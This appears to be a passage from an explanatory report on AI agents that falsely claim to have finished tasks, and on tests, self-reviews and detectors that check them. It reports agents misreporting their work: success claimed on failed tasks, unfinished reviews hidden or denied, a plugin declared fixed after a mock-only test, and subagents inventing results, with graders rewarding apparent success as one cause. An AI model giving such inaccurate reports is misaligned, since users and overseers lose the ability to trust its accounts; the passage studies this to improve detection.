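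*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured completion claims on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. It compared each claim with the final state of the apps' database, so the check didn't rely on the agent's own report. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. The share of success claims that were false could be very different. For example, if an agent always claims success and fails 10% of the time, only 10% of its claims are false, even though all of its failures come with a claim of success.

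The problem also occurs in simulated robot tasks. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared language models' beliefs about these tasks with the state of the simulated world. Every model that failed any tasks claimed to have succeeded at some of them.

Anthropic reports that in its automated audit of model behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

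Training may encourage false claims if the grader can't tell finished work from a false report of it. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Yet the three later GPT-5.6 models still hid or denied that work was missing in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit failure on impossible tasks may not teach it to admit that it left a possible task unfinished.

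### Why a model's own tests can miss its mistakes

Agents can check code by writing tests and running them, as in *Reflexion*. This is only partly an outside check, because the model chooses what to test and what result to expect.

When a model writes tests for its own code, the tests compare the code with the model's interpretation of the task, so they can catch slips in the code but not a misinterpretation that is in both the code and the tests. Suppose a shop wants free delivery for orders over $50, and a model takes this to include orders of exactly $50. If it writes code and a test on that basis, the test passes although both are wrong. If the model had typed 5 instead of 50 in the code, a test that a $20 order is charged for delivery would have caught the mistake.

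A second model could help by writing tests from the instructions without seeing the code, though an ambiguous instruction may mislead both models. An example from the user, such as "a $50 order is charged for delivery", would resolve the ambiguity.

Tests can also leave out the situation where the code fails. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a plugin kept hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin, which then passed a test in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that it should start normally, but the test had used a mock client instead of the real services. The plugin hung again when the user tried it.

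In another session, an agent had to make sure new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent said all tasks were complete. But the code skipped the indexes for any table whose key already combined several columns, and the tests didn't cover a table like that with missing indexes.

### Two research papers that the experts rejected

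Software tests at least give a definite result, but often no test can settle whether a research study is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives a different kind of data.

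Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. Each could send its draft to a subagent, a separate instance of the model that saw only the paper and a review form. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the tabular-data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' own checks had found many of the same faults. A human expert complained that the personas paper's main traits appeared "hand-picked", and the agent's final self-review included the same word. The expert on the tabular-data paper objected that a few failed methods couldn't show that no method would work, and the self-review contained nearly the same objection. Over fifteen rounds of revision, no self-review recommended acceptance.

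The verdicts were right and the critiques were often good, but the revisions didn't fix the papers. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both had time to do more and finished with over half their model budget unspent. The self-reviews may have contributed by listing fundamental faults alongside minor ones and usually giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

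Both papers were bad, so they can't show how well the self-reviewer would recognise a good one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The human graders had also answered the same questions themselves and knew that AI had written the papers, which may have influenced their scores.

The team repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The agent again rejected its own drafts in self-review, and its paper again had underpowered experiments and no new contribution. So these failures weren't unique to Claude or to one set of software, though two research questions are a small sample.

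Neither Claude agent falsely claimed to have written a good paper. They submitted their drafts with reports that the self-review was a "Weak Reject", and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. Their harder problem was deciding what to do after a check found a serious fault.

### Errors that agents found and fixed

The same agents were much better at fixing engineering problems. They ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one, a bug in the agent software that the researchers had to fix. When four rented computers kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. These faults were probably easier to fix because crashes and error messages act as an outside check, whereas a badly chosen dataset produces no error message.

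But some of the agents' successful checks didn't depend on a crash. In the tabular-data project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the personas project, the agent tested a rival method and accepted a result that overturned its paper's main claim.

The researchers also found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before they reached the final paper, perhaps partly because it had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents for file reviews, the agents opened more files but were no more honest about the reviews they didn't finish.

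A separate checking pass can also catch many false reports if it has the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions and their results. Its instructions are based on the kinds of false claims the researchers had found in other sessions. They used 2,356 claims from 409 real reports to compare the detector with the same model given only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

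| Checker | False or unsupported claims missed | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a general request | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with detailed instructions | 13.0% | 2.2% |

Telling the model what to look for cut the false acceptance rate by two-thirds without causing more false alarms. The 13% rate is about half of GPT-5.5's rate on the university-level proofs, but comparing a report with a record is a different and probably easier task. The detector can tell from the record that an agent never ran a test, for example, but the record may not show that the agent misunderstood what the user wanted.
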